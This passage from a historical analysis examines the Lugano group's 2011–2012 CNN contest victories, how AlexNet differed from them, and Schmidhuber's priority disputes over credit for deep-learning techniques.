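The organisers compared the committee with the best person using McNemar's test, which counts only the images that one classified correctly and the other got wrong. If the two were equally good, these images should divide about evenly between them. The p-value was 0.01366, meaning that a division at least as uneven as the one observed would then occur about once in 73 trials. The same person did significantly better than every other program in the final.

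The committee's lead is less certain than the p-value suggests, because the test treats each image as separate evidence. At 30 images per sign, the 12,630 images show 421 physical signs, and a program that fails on one image of a sign will often fail on others. The committee misread about half the images of a single right-of-way sign, in which overexposure had bleached out the yellow centre, and these made up more than 15% of its errors. It beat the best person by about 30 images, as many as one sign contributed.

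The results for different types of sign show where the lead came from.

| Type of sign | Committee | Best human | New York CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47% | 98.32% | 98.61% |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93% | 99.87% | 99.87% |
| End of a restriction | 99.72% | 98.89% | 94.44% |
| Mandatory (blue) | 99.89% | 100.00% | 97.18% |
| Danger (triangular) | 99.07% | 99.21% | 98.03% |
| Signs with a unique shape | 99.22% | 100.00% | 98.63% |

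About a third of the images show speed limits. Going by the percentages, the person made about 70 errors on those and the committee about 22. On all the other signs, the person made about 28 errors and the committee about 46. The committee won overall because it was much better at reading the numbers on speed-limit signs.

The person mostly failed on speed limits in small, blurred images, where a single digit covers only a few pixels, and made no errors on images larger than 45 pixels. The programs did somewhat worse on the largest images, probably because nearby signs show more motion blur. The committee's advantage was therefore on small images of distant signs, where it would matter least on the road, because a driver who cannot yet read a sign can wait until it is closer. The organisers noted that the test was unfamiliar to the volunteers and did not resemble real traffic.

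Schmidhuber (2012), in *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, a web page he last updated in 2022, credits the network with the first superhuman result in a computer vision contest. He says its error rate was half that of humans and a third that of its closest competitor. The final results match both ratios if "humans" means the average volunteer. The best volunteer made only about 1.4 times as many errors as the committee.

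"Superhuman" fairly describes the committee's score on small cropped images from a fixed list of 43 signs. It does not extend to reading road signs in general, because the committee did not have to find the signs in a street scene. It also did not apply to all CNNs in 2011, since the New York network scored slightly above the volunteers in the online stage but below them in the final.

GTSRB's *Results* page lists a later CNN with 99.71%, which corresponds to about 37 errors.

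### Neuron boundaries in brain tissue

Entrants in the contest at the 2012 International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging (ISBI) had to outline nerve cells in electron microscope images, rather than give each image a label. To map the connections in a brain, neuroscientists cut the tissue into thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each nerve cell from slice to slice. One reconstruction of about 1,000 neurons in a mouse retina took 20,000 hours of human labour, even though software did most of the work. In *Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics*, Arganda-Carreras, Turaga and colleagues (2015) describe how they organised the contest to attract researchers from outside this small field.

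The training data were 30 consecutive slices of a fruit-fly larva's nerve cord, each 512 pixels square, on which an expert had drawn the boundaries between cells. The programs had to draw the boundaries on 30 further slices while ignoring similar-looking membranes inside the cells. Two experts labelled the test slices independently and then reconciled their versions. The rules on the official contest page, ImageJ's *Segmentation of neuronal structures in EM stacks challenge*, prohibited any other training data. IDSIA's network classified each pixel separately, using the square of image around it, so the 30 training slices supplied nearly eight million examples, though neighbouring ones overlapped heavily.

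The organisers had to decide what should count as an error, and counting wrong pixels would be misleading. If a program draws a boundary slightly too far to the left, it gets many pixels wrong but still separates the two cells. If it leaves a one-pixel gap in the boundary, it gets almost every pixel right but joins the two cells into one, a mistake that a person then has to correct.

The official score, based on a measure called the Rand index, therefore considers pairs of pixels. Let p_ij be the share of pixels that lie in segment i of the program's drawing and in segment j of the experts' drawing. Let s_i be the share in the program's segment i, and t_j the share in the experts' segment j. The score is

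V = Σ p_ij² / (½ Σ s_i² + ½ Σ t_j²).

The score's numerator is the probability that two randomly chosen pixels lie in the same segment in both the program's drawing and the experts'. Its denominator is the average of the probability that they share a segment in the program's drawing and the probability that they share one in the experts'. A perfect drawing scores 1.

Suppose an image contains two cells of equal size. If the program misses the boundary and draws one large segment, the numerator is ½² + ½² = 0.5. The program's sum is 1 and the experts' is 0.5, so the score is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. If the program finds both cells but cuts one in half, the numerator is 0.375 and the denominator 0.4375, so the score is 0.86. To make the score less sensitive to the thickness of the lines, the organisers left out the pixels on the experts' boundaries.

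The organisers announced the contest in October 2011. By 11 January 2012 nobody had submitted anything, so they moved the deadline from 1 February to 1 March. Thirteen teams then made 86 submissions, and six of them held first place at some point. IDSIA took the lead on 24 February and kept it. The leaderboard used only 10 of the 30 test images, and the final scores below come from the other 20, so a team could not have gained by tuning its program to the leaderboard.

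| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Second expert, compared with the reconciled version | 0.971 ± 0.003 |
| IDSIA | 0.944 ± 0.011 |
| BlackEagles | 0.929 ± 0.008 |
| ETH Zurich | 0.927 ± 0.008 |
| University of Utah | 0.915 ± 0.016 |

The lead of 0.015 was not much larger than the uncertainty in IDSIA's own score. A second comparison by the organisers is better evidence for the win. A program that draws more boundaries wrongly joins fewer cells but wrongly divides more. For every rival entry, some setting of IDSIA's program did better on both kinds of error.

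Arganda-Carreras and colleagues later found a weakness in their scoring. When they tried an alternative score from information theory, IDSIA still came first, with 0.968, but Utah moved up to second with 0.967, a difference that was not statistically significant. BlackEagles, which had drawn unusually thick boundaries, fell to seventh, and both scores turned out to depend on thickness. The organisers then took each team's best submission up to November 2013 and thinned the lines to about one pixel. On the Rand score, IDSIA then had 0.978, BlackEagles 0.973 and the second human expert 0.990. IDSIA stayed first among the original entries and still scored below the expert, but its lead over BlackEagles shrank by two thirds.

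This report lists four members of the Lugano group as co-authors, along with members of six other teams. The organisers did not enter the contest, and three of them designed the scores and wrote the text, so the co-authorship is little reason to doubt the ranking.

IDSIA had never worked with electron-microscope images. Its network learned directly from the pixels, whereas some of its rivals relied heavily on hand-designed features. The first reports of CNNs being used in this field, in 2007, had met with scepticism. Arganda-Carreras and colleagues suggest that the 2012 workshop may have been the turning point, and by the time of a 2014 conference CNNs had become a dominant method for finding cell boundaries.

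### Dividing cells in breast tumours

Pathologists count the dividing cells in a tumour sample to help judge how the disease will develop. The cells are small and vary widely in shape, so they are easy to confuse with other objects on the slide. Roux, Racoceanu and colleagues set up a contest for the 2012 International Conference on Pattern Recognition (ICPR) in which programs had to find these cells, and described it in *Mitosis detection in breast cancer histological images* (2013).

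The pathology department of the Pitié-Salpêtrière Hospital in Paris provided five stained slides of breast cancer. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Computer-Aided Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, the contest organisers imaged ten small areas of each slide with two ordinary slide scanners and a microscope that captured ten bands of colour. For the images from one of the scanners, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histopathology Images* reports 226 dividing cells in the 35 training areas and 101 in the 15 test areas. Each area measured roughly 2,000 by 2,000 pixels and contained about seven dividing cells on average for a program to find.

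The measure was the F-score, which penalises both missed cells and false alarms:

F = 2 × (cells correctly marked) / (all cells marked + all cells really dividing).

*Deep Learning for Semantic Segmentation vs. Classification in Computational Pathology* reports that IDSIA scored 0.782. A program that marked 90 cells in the test areas, 75 of them correctly, would score about the same, 150/(90 + 101) = 0.785. Pathologists could not have relied on such a program alone, because a program with this score misses many cells or raises many false alarms.

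The claim that the win was clear comes from the winners, the Lugano group, who wrote in the abstract of *Mitosis detection in breast cancer histology images with deep neural networks* (2013) that they outperformed the other contestants "by a significant margin". With 101 cells to find, one more hit or miss changes the score by more than half a percentage point, so a lead of one or two points would have meant little.

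The contest was also narrow because all the images came from five slides, so it did not test how well a program handles differences in tissue and staining between patients. A successor in 2013 used images from 12 patients for training and 11 others for testing, with more than a thousand labelled cells. Schmidhuber reports that his group won that contest too, against 13 other entries. If so, the first result did not depend on those five slides.

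Like IDSIA, Cosatto and Malon (2013) applied a CNN to the problem. Their system for the same contest, described in *Classification of mitotic figures with convolutional neural networks and seeded blob features*, combined a CNN with hand-designed measurements of each cell nucleus, such as its colour, texture and shape. At least two groups therefore used CNNs in this contest, as in the traffic-sign contest.

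### The claim of an unbroken record

Schmidhuber writes that from 2011 to 2012 the network "won every contest it entered" and lists four victories with their dates. The table compares them with the other records.

| Contest and task | Conference or deadline | Schmidhuber's date | IDSIA | Best rival | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICDAR, offline characters | 18–21 September 2011 | May 2011 | 92.18% | 91.87% (Hong Kong) | 1st |
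| ICDAR, online characters | 18–21 September 2011 | not listed | 93.06% | 95.77% (Vision Objects) | 4th |
| GTSRB, online stage | before the August final | not listed | 98.98% | 98.97% (New York) | 1st |
| GTSRB, final | 31 July–5 August 2011 | August 2011 | 99.46% | 98.31% (New York) | 1st |
| ISBI, neuron boundaries | deadline 1 March 2012 | March 2012 | 0.944 | 0.929 (BlackEagles) | 1st |
| ICPR, dividing cells | 2012 conference | 10 September 2012 | 0.782 | "significant margin", per IDSIA | 1st |

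The claim holds only if the whole Chinese handwriting competition is counted as one contest and judged by its offline result. The organisers evaluated the tasks separately, and three other groups beat IDSIA in one of them. It would be accurate to say that IDSIA took first place in at least one task at each of the four events. That is still an unusual record, because the four problems had little in common and the group was new to at least one of them.

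Two of Schmidhuber's dates fit the official ones. The traffic-sign final took place at a conference that ended on 5 August 2011, and the ISBI organisers planned to notify teams of their results on 2 March 2012. His date for the Chinese handwriting contest is four months before the conference. He may be using the date when entrants learned their results, as he does for ISBI, whose conference was in May. By conference dates, the traffic-sign victory came first and the Chinese handwriting victory second. Schmidhuber's own date for the ICPR result, 10 September 2012, would put it at most a few weeks before AlexNet's win.

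He also calls the network "the first pure CNN to win contests". The word "pure" allows for an earlier win by a system in which a CNN was only one component. IDSIA's own entry in the online traffic-sign stage combined a CNN with other components. In their reports on the traffic-sign and neuron contests, the organisers do not say whether a CNN had won a vision contest before, so the reports cannot settle his claim. A narrower claim has independent support from Zhang and colleagues, one of whom had helped to organise the Chinese competition. They describe IDSIA's 2011 entry as the first use of a CNN for handwritten Chinese characters.

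## What AlexNet did differently

The Lugano group won its contests on characters, road signs and microscope images. ILSVRC, the yearly ImageNet contest, used ordinary photographs from the web. The full ImageNet collection had about 15 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories, labelled by workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The contest used 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million photographs for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a program during development) and 150,000 for the final test.

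Programs could give five guesses per image, because a photograph may show both a dog and cherries while its label names only one of them. The top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the five guesses, and the top-1 error is the share whose correct label is not the first guess.

### What the two groups shared

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with the same basic design as Lugano's. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also trained theirs by backpropagation on labelled images only. The Toronto group expected unsupervised pre-training to help but left it out to keep the experiments simple.

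Both groups had the same model of graphics card. The computer that Cireşan and colleagues described in January 2011 held two GTX 480s and two GTX 580s, and AlexNet was trained on two GTX 580s.

Both groups also altered their training images. The Lugano group rotated, stretched and shifted them. The Toronto group reduced each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out a random square of 224 by 224, which it mirrored half the time. Cropping and mirroring gave up to 2,048 versions of each photograph, most of them nearly identical. Without the random squares, the network overfitted so badly that the group would have had to make it much smaller. The Toronto group also varied the colours slightly to imitate changes in lighting.

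The groups corrected the weights differently too. Lugano did so after every image, Toronto after every batch of 128. For each weight w, the Toronto program kept a running step v and updated both as follows:

v ← 0.9v − 0.0005εw − εg
w ← w + v

Here g is the average slope of the error over the batch, and ε sets the size of the corrections. The term 0.9v carries over most of the previous step, and the middle term pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The group started ε at 0.01 and divided it by ten whenever the validation error stopped improving, three times in all.

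### The network layer by layer

The weights in this table are calculated from the published layer sizes.

| Layer | Filters | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolution | 96 of 11 × 11 × 3 | 96 maps of 55 × 55 | 34,848 |
| 2, convolution | 256 of 5 × 5 × 48 | 256 maps of 27 × 27 | 307,200 |
| 3, convolution | 384 of 3 × 3 × 256 | 384 maps of 13 × 13 | 884,736 |
| 4, convolution | 384 of 3 × 3 × 192 | 384 maps of 13 × 13 | 663,552 |
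| 5, convolution | 256 of 3 × 3 × 192 | 256 maps of 13 × 13 | 442,368 |
| 6, fully connected | | 4,096 units | 37,748,736 |
| 7, fully connected | | 4,096 units | 16,777,216 |
| 8, fully connected | | 1,000 scores | 4,096,000 |

Max-pooling follows layers 1, 2 and 5. The last number in each filter size is the number of maps the filter reads. The weights total 60,954,656, which is consistent with the 60 million that Krizhevsky and colleagues state.

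AlexNet's three fully connected layers hold 96% of its weights but account for only about 8% of its multiplications. The five convolutional layers have 2.3 million weights in total.

### Rectified linear units

In place of Lugano's tanh curve, AlexNet's hidden layers used the rectified linear unit (ReLU):

f(x) = max(0, x).

In AlexNet's units, a sum of 3 gives an output of 3, and a sum of −3 gives 0. The slope is 1 for every positive sum, so when the sum is positive, backpropagation passes the correction through the unit without shrinking it. Three of Lugano's units in a row, each with a sum of 3, would shrink it to about 1/2,000 of its size, not counting the effect of the weights between them.

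The ReLU's own weakness is that a unit learns nothing from an image when its sum is negative, because the slope there is zero. To give the units positive sums early in training, the Toronto group started the constants added to those sums at 1 in most of the hidden layers.

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested the ReLU on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A four-layer CNN with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh units. They had tuned the learning rate separately for each version, so the comparison was fair. They ranked the ReLU first among AlexNet's unusual features and wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. In slides for the contest workshop, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) labelled tanh "very bad (slow to train)".

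The test measured training speed on small images and did not show whether a tanh network would end up less accurate given enough time. If the factor of six also held for ImageNet, training AlexNet with tanh would have taken about a month instead of five to six days.

### Dropout

A label for one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits. AlexNet had 60 million weights to learn from those labels, so it was prone to overfitting.

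Dropout reduces this risk. For every training image, the program sets the output of each unit in a layer to zero with probability 0.5, independently of the others. A dropped unit contributes nothing to the scores and receives no correction. After training, the program uses all the units but multiplies their outputs by 0.5.

Suppose a unit receives outputs of 2, 4, 1 and 3 from the layer below, all with a weight of 1, for a total of 10. During training, on average half of this total gets through, which is 5. In the finished network all four outputs arrive, and their sum is halved, which also gives 5.

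Krizhevsky and colleagues applied dropout in layers 6 and 7, turning off each unit at random half the time during training so that no unit could rely on any particular other unit. They also saw dropout as a way to get the benefit of combining many networks with less computation, because each image trains a different smaller network and all these networks share their weights. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

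Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that AlexNet overfitted substantially without dropout, but they gave no error rate for that version. With two colleagues, they had already compared ImageNet networks with and without dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). They found that adding large fully connected layers "leads to a big improvement with dropout but makes things worse without dropout", so they left these layers out of their network without dropout. Most of AlexNet's weights were in such layers, which would have made its results worse without dropout.

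### One network on two cards

A GTX 580 had 3 GB of memory, and according to the slides AlexNet needed about 2 GB on each of two cards. The Toronto group put half of each layer on each card. To limit traffic between the cards, they connected the filters of layers 2, 4 and 5 only to maps on the same card, while layer 3 and the fully connected layers took input from both.

Krizhevsky and colleagues called the resulting architecture "somewhat similar" to Lugano's multi-column design. Lugano's columns were separate networks, but the two halves of AlexNet exchanged data throughout training and could specialise in different features. In every run, the first-layer filters on one card came to respond mainly to colour, and those on the other card responded little to it.

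### Tests of the components

AlexNet also had two smaller novelties. One was response normalisation, which damps a unit when units at the same position in neighbouring maps respond strongly. If a_i is the unit's output, the normalised output is

b_i = a_i / (2 + 0.0001 Σ a_j²)^0.75,

where the sum runs over five adjacent maps, including the unit's own. The other was overlapping pooling, in which the program took the maximum over squares 3 pixels wide but placed them only 2 pixels apart.

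The table shows how much each component improved the error rate, in percentage points.

| Component | Top-1 gain | Top-5 gain |
|---|---|---|
| One middle convolutional layer | about 2 | not stated |
| Two cards, compared with one card and half as many filters | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging the scores for ten squares cut from each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Colour changes in training | over 1 | not stated |
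| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| ReLU | not stated | not stated |
| Dropout | not stated | not stated |

The loss of about two points from removing a layer is large given how few weights the layer holds. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that no convolutional layer held more than 1% of the weights. By the count above, layer 3 holds 1.5%, but the difference hardly affects their conclusion that depth mattered.

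Comparing the two-card network with the one-card version slightly understates the benefit of a wider network, because the one-card version kept its last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers at full size and was therefore more than half as big.

The four top-5 gains in the table total 4.0 points. On the 2010 contest images, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published result by others. If the gains are additive, a version without all four would have had an error of about 21% and still led by nearly 5 points. The table has no figures for ReLU and dropout, and those would matter more than the four it does have.

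Such tests are missing perhaps because one full training run occupied two GPUs for most of a week. Even four years later, *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016) used photographs shrunk to about 128 pixels so that a network of AlexNet's type could train within 24 hours on a newer GPU.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The Toronto group entered under the team name SuperVision. The results published by ImageNet show two SuperVision entries far ahead of everyone else.

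| Best entries | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| SuperVision, with extra training data | 15.3% |
| SuperVision, contest data only | 16.4% |
| ISI (University of Tokyo) | 26.2% |
| Oxford | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% |

The error rate usually quoted for AlexNet, 15.3%, comes from the entry that used extra data. That entry averaged seven networks, two of which were first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million photographs and then on the contest images. This pre-training was supervised, since the photographs were labelled. The entry that averaged five networks trained only on the contest data had an error rate of 16.4%, and it would still have won by almost ten percentage points.

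A single AlexNet had an error rate of 18.2% on the validation images. In the group's experience, error rates on the validation and test images were almost the same, so one network accounted for 8.0 points of SuperVision's 10.9-point lead over the runner-up. Averaging five networks added 1.8 points to the lead, and including the two networks with extra training added another 1.1.

ISI, Oxford and XRCE/INRIA finished within one point of each other. All three used Fisher vectors, long lists of statistics about hand-designed measurements of small patches of the image. They seem to have been close to the limit of what that method could do at the time.

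ImageNet's later analysis found that SuperVision beat ISI in nearly all categories, so the win did not depend on a few easy ones. SuperVision also won the task of locating the object, with an error of 33.5% compared with Oxford's 50.0%. On an older and larger selection of 10,184 categories, a version of AlexNet with one more convolutional layer had a top-5 error of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published result by others.

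### The two systems side by side

The Lugano group's best-known contest win came from its traffic-sign network, but its network for Chinese characters was closer to AlexNet in the amount of training data. The February 2012 paper by Cireşan and colleagues gives the layer sizes of both Lugano networks. The numbers of weights and multiplications are calculated on the assumption that each map takes input from every map in the layer below.

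| | Traffic signs | Chinese characters | AlexNet | AlexNet ÷ signs | AlexNet ÷ characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.54 million | 3.48 million | 61.0 million | 40 | 18 |
| Weights in convolutional layers | 0.85 million | 0.80 million | 2.33 million | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Training images | 26,640 | 938,679 | 1.2 million | 45 | 1.3 |
| Pixels per image | 2,304 | 2,304 | 50,176 | 22 | 22 |
| Categories | 43 | 3,755 | 1,000 | 23 | 0.27 |
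| Multiplications per image | 126 million | 75 million | 724 million | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| GPU-hours per network | 5.9 | a few days | 240 to 288 | 41 to 49 | |

The number of traffic-sign images comes from Cireşan and colleagues. Entrants in the final could use 39,210 images, which would lower the ratio to 31. The 5.9 GPU-hours are based on the group's own account of the training time. The contest organisers gave a lower figure, which would mean AlexNet took at least 120 times as long.

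AlexNet had 40 times as many weights as the traffic-sign network, but its convolutional layers had less than three times as many. Nearly all the additional weights were in the fully connected layers.

### Scale or technique

In *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution*, Schmidhuber (2021) grants that ReLU and dropout helped but holds that they were "not really required to win vision contests". He argues that the only important task at the time was using GPUs to speed up known ways of training CNNs. His group's victories with tanh units and no dropout prove that neither technique was required in the contests it entered, but not that the same was true of ImageNet, which had much larger and more varied images.

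For ImageNet, the claim is more convincing about ReLU than about dropout, because a laboratory using tanh units could have trained for longer or bought more GPUs. Without dropout, a laboratory would have had to leave out the large fully connected layers and give up the "big improvement" that Hinton and his colleagues measured. It might have found another remedy for overfitting, such as Lugano's stronger distortions, but neither group's papers report testing this on ImageNet.

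The Toronto researchers gave much of the credit to scale. They wrote in 2012 that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. In a prologue and epilogue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they attributed the failure of deep networks in the 1980s to a lack of labelled data and computing power, and called the ImageNet dataset "the essential missing ingredient". One network that was first trained on all 15 million photographs had an error of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for a network trained on the contest data alone. But it also had an extra convolutional layer, so the comparison is only a rough check on the value of more data.

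Scale and technique are hard to separate, since dropout made the large layers useful and ReLU shortened the training. Program speed also mattered, and Toronto had the advantage in GPU code, which Schmidhuber emphasises. Lugano's Chinese-character network took 3.4 hours for one pass through its training images. AlexNet's 90 passes took five to six days on two cards, or about 3 GPU-hours each, although it had more images and needed almost ten times as many multiplications per image. If Lugano used one card, Toronto's program did roughly ten times as much arithmetic per GPU-hour. Much of the difference probably came from processing 128 images at once, which gives the GPU far more work to do in parallel.

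At the speed of the Chinese-character network, training a network of AlexNet's size for 90 passes would have taken about five months on one card. The actual time would probably have been shorter, because Lugano's program ran more efficiently on large networks than on small ones.

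## The priority disputes

In their 2012 paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues cited the Lugano group and compared its multi-column design with their own. The public quarrel over credit began in 2015, when *Nature* published "Deep Learning", a survey by Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. They wrote that CNNs "were largely forsaken by the mainstream computer-vision and machine-learning communities" until the ImageNet contest of 2012.

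### The critique of the *Nature* review

In June, Schmidhuber (2015) replied with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, which listed nine points on which he thought LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had failed to credit earlier researchers. "Deep learning conspiracy" was a name the three used for themselves. He called a sentence about CNNs in their Nature review misleading, because Lugano's GPU-trained committees had won the traffic-sign contest in 2011 and broken several records. He also described AlexNet as "very similar" to the Lugano system.

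LeCun, Bengio and Hinton were describing what most researchers used, while Schmidhuber was describing what had won contests. The 2012 ImageNet results support the review's account of computer vision, since the next three teams after Toronto all relied on hand-designed features. But the sentence omits that CNNs had already taken the top two places in a traffic-sign contest with more than 20 teams.

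Most of Schmidhuber's other points concerned much older work. He named Alexey Ivakhnenko, who published a learning method for networks with several layers in 1965, and Seppo Linnainmaa, who published the modern form of backpropagation in 1970. He also thought the review had broken the rule that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it, and the person who popularizes it should get credit only for that. Under the rule as he stated it, researchers who unknowingly reinvent something must say so once they find out.

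### The Honda Prize and Hinton's answer

Hinton received the 2019 Honda Prize for his research on deep learning. Schmidhuber responded in 2020 with a 6,300-word critique listing "six false and/or misleading attributions of credit to Dr. Hinton", according to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*. He granted that Hinton had made significant contributions to neural networks, but objected that Honda had credited him with other people's inventions, including backpropagation, and that Hinton's best-known papers had encouraged this by not mentioning earlier work.

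Hinton answered on Reddit within days. "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," he wrote. He said David Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the two of them failed to cite the earlier inventors when they first published on it together because they did not know this history. He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, meaning useful features in the middle layers, and to have made the method popular by doing so. He called press reports that he had invented it "completely wrong" and said this would be his last word on the matter.

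Hinton's answer comes close to settling the backpropagation dispute by Schmidhuber's own rule. Hinton claimed credit for popularizing backpropagation, gave up credit for inventing it, and admitted the missing citations. But the admission came 34 years after the 1986 paper, in a Reddit post rather than a scientific journal. Schmidhuber has continued to object that Hinton's later surveys did not correct the record. Hinton's answer did not address the Lugano contests.

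### The Turing Award

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave its 2018 Turing Award to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun. Schmidhuber published a critique in June 2020 and then a longer report. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) presented the report to a mailing list as a point-by-point account of factual errors in the ACM's justification and asked readers for further references. The omissions he listed included Shun-ichi Amari's training of deep networks in 1967 and Kunihiko Fukushima's rectified linear unit (ReLU) of 1969 and CNN architecture of 1979.

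The complaint about CNNs has some basis. *Neural Net Worth*, an article in the association's magazine, Communications of the ACM, stated flatly that LeCun developed convolutional neural networks, but their development took at least three steps. Fukushima designed the layered architecture. According to Schmidhuber, Alex Waibel then combined convolutions with backpropagation in 1987 to recognise speech. LeCun's group trained a convolutional network on images in 1989, and Schmidhuber grants that the team made important improvements, especially for images.

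### The Nobel Prize

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) that John Hopfield of Princeton University and Hinton had won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Hopfield had created a network that stores and reconstructs patterns, and Hinton had invented a method for finding properties in data without human guidance.

In *IAIFI Research Panel*, Bradford (2025) invited a machine-learning mailing list to a discussion of the award. Schmidhuber replied on the list that the award was "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He argued that Amari had published the learning version of Hopfield's network in 1972, ten years before Hopfield. Hopfield knew of Amari, since he cited two of Amari's later papers on another subject, but he did not cite the 1972 paper. Schmidhuber made similar charges about Hinton's work from 1985 and 2006. He did not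 mention the image contests of 2011 and 2012.

Schmidhuber's evidence consists of dates and missing citations, which can show that a paper failed to give credit but not that its writers copied anything. His definition of "plagiarism" includes the unintentional kind, and he allowed that some of this may have been unintentional. He considers it deliberate once the researchers keep omitting the earlier work from later surveys. He also acknowledged that Hopfield had added an analysis of how many patterns the network can store and a proof that it settles into a stable state. But his view of Hinton had hardened since 2020, when he had spoken of significant contributions. He now wrote that neither laureate had created any of the important algorithms of modern AI.

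Other researchers objected too. In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, the neural-network theorist Stephen Grossberg wrote that he had been too busy building research centres, a society and a journal to fight for priority. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Marcus quoted Steve Hanson, whom he called a long-time defender of Hinton, as agreeing that the Nobel committee did not know the history of neural networks very well.

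### Later claims

Schmidhuber (2025), in *Who invented deep residual learning?*, turned to what he describes as the most cited scientific article of the 21st century. It introduced ResNet, a very deep CNN that won the ImageNet contest in 2015. His argument, already present on his 2021 page, is that ResNet is a special case of the Highway Network, which his own group had published seven months earlier. If x is the input from the layer below and h(x) is the layer's ordinary computation, a Highway layer outputs

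g(x)·x + t(x)·h(x).

The gates g and t control how much of each part gets through. Fixing both at 1 gives x + h(x), which is a ResNet layer. Schmidhuber cites work by his own group in which the two types of network performed about equally well on ImageNet. A defender of ResNet could still say that finding that the gates were unnecessary was itself a discovery.

The fixed connection may be much older than either network. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier traces it to a June 1991 thesis by Sepp Hochreiter, then Schmidhuber's student, which proposed residual connections with a weight of 1.0. akmaier accepts that the Munich ideas of 1991 match the designs in use today, but warns in the essay's subtitle against "erasing the decades that made it scale".

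In September 2026, Schmidhuber wrote in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* that he had published the first concrete algorithms for self-improving programs in his diploma thesis.

### What the word "first" covers

The argument about the Lugano network mixes several claims. The table gives the earliest documented case for each.

| Claim | Earliest documented case | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network run on a GPU | Oh and Jung | 2004 |
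| CNN trained on a GPU | Chellapilla and colleagues | 2006 |
| Contest won with the help of a CNN | three TRECVID contests | 2009 |
| Vision contest won by a GPU-trained CNN without other methods | Lugano | 2011 |
| Better than the average volunteer at traffic signs | Lugano and New York, online stage | 2011 |
| Better than the best volunteer at traffic signs | Lugano, final | 2011 |
| Contest on large everyday photographs won by a CNN | AlexNet | 2012 |

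Schmidhuber does not claim either of the GPU firsts for Lugano, and in 2015 he criticised LeCun, Bengio and Hinton for not citing Oh and Jung. His 2021 page says the Lugano network was "much deeper and faster" than the GPU-trained CNNs of 2006. That is true, but graphics cards had improved for five years between the two, and the comparison leaves out the GPU programs of 2009 and 2010.

The word "pure" narrows Schmidhuber's claim about contests. On the 2021 page he calls the network "the first pure deep CNN to win computer vision contests" and does not mention earlier victories. But in his 2015 critique he notes that researchers had won three contests "with the help of" CNNs in 2009, at TRECVID, a yearly evaluation of programs that search and analyse video. If the winning systems combined CNNs with other methods, they were not pure CNNs, and none of the contest records contradicts his claim.

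Whether Lugano was first to beat humans depends on which humans its system is compared with. In 2015 Schmidhuber wrote that the system was "twice better than humans", which is true only in comparison with the average volunteer. He was more careful in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, where he spoke of the first network to recognise "certain patterns better than a human".

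If the standard is the average volunteer, Lugano shares the honour with New York, because both entries beat the volunteers in the online stage. Only the New York entry, from LeCun's group, was a pure CNN, so by this measure it was the first pure CNN to beat people in the contest. However, it led the volunteers by only about 20 images and fell behind them in the final. Only Lugano's committee met the stricter standard of beating the best individual. The organisers compared people and programs only on their own images, so their results do not rule out an earlier machine victory in another contest.

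The least disputed claim for AlexNet is that it was the first GPU-trained convolutional network to recognise objects in large everyday photographs. The Lugano group had tested its networks on photographs only 32 pixels square, and none of its four contests involved recognising everyday objects.

Schmidhuber's chronology makes the gap between his network and AlexNet look longer than it was. He dates his own network by its first report and contest victories, but writes that AlexNet "joined the party in Dec 2012", when the Toronto group's conference paper appeared. AlexNet had won its contest in September, within weeks of Lugano's fourth victory.

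### Older claims to AlexNet's techniques

Schmidhuber also objects that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did not cite the original work behind two techniques they emphasised. He traces the ReLU to Fukushima's 1969 paper on extracting visual features and also lists a 1973 paper by Christoph von der Malsburg. Fukushima has a strong claim, because the function max(0, x) is so simple that there is little room to dispute that the old and new versions are the same. But he published it a year before the work that Schmidhuber credits with modern backpropagation, so he can hardly have chosen it for the property that mattered in AlexNet, which is that backpropagated corrections pass through it without shrinking. The Toronto group's contribution was to measure how much faster a deep CNN learned with the ReLU.

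Priority for dropout is less clear. Schmidhuber calls it a variant of the stochastic delta rule, which Stephen J. Hanson published in 1990. Hanson's method adds random noise to the weights during training and adapts the amount as the network learns. Dropout randomly switches off units, which has the same effect as setting all their outgoing weights to zero, so both methods randomly disturb the network during training. In 2018 Hanson and a co-author argued that dropout is a special case of his rule.

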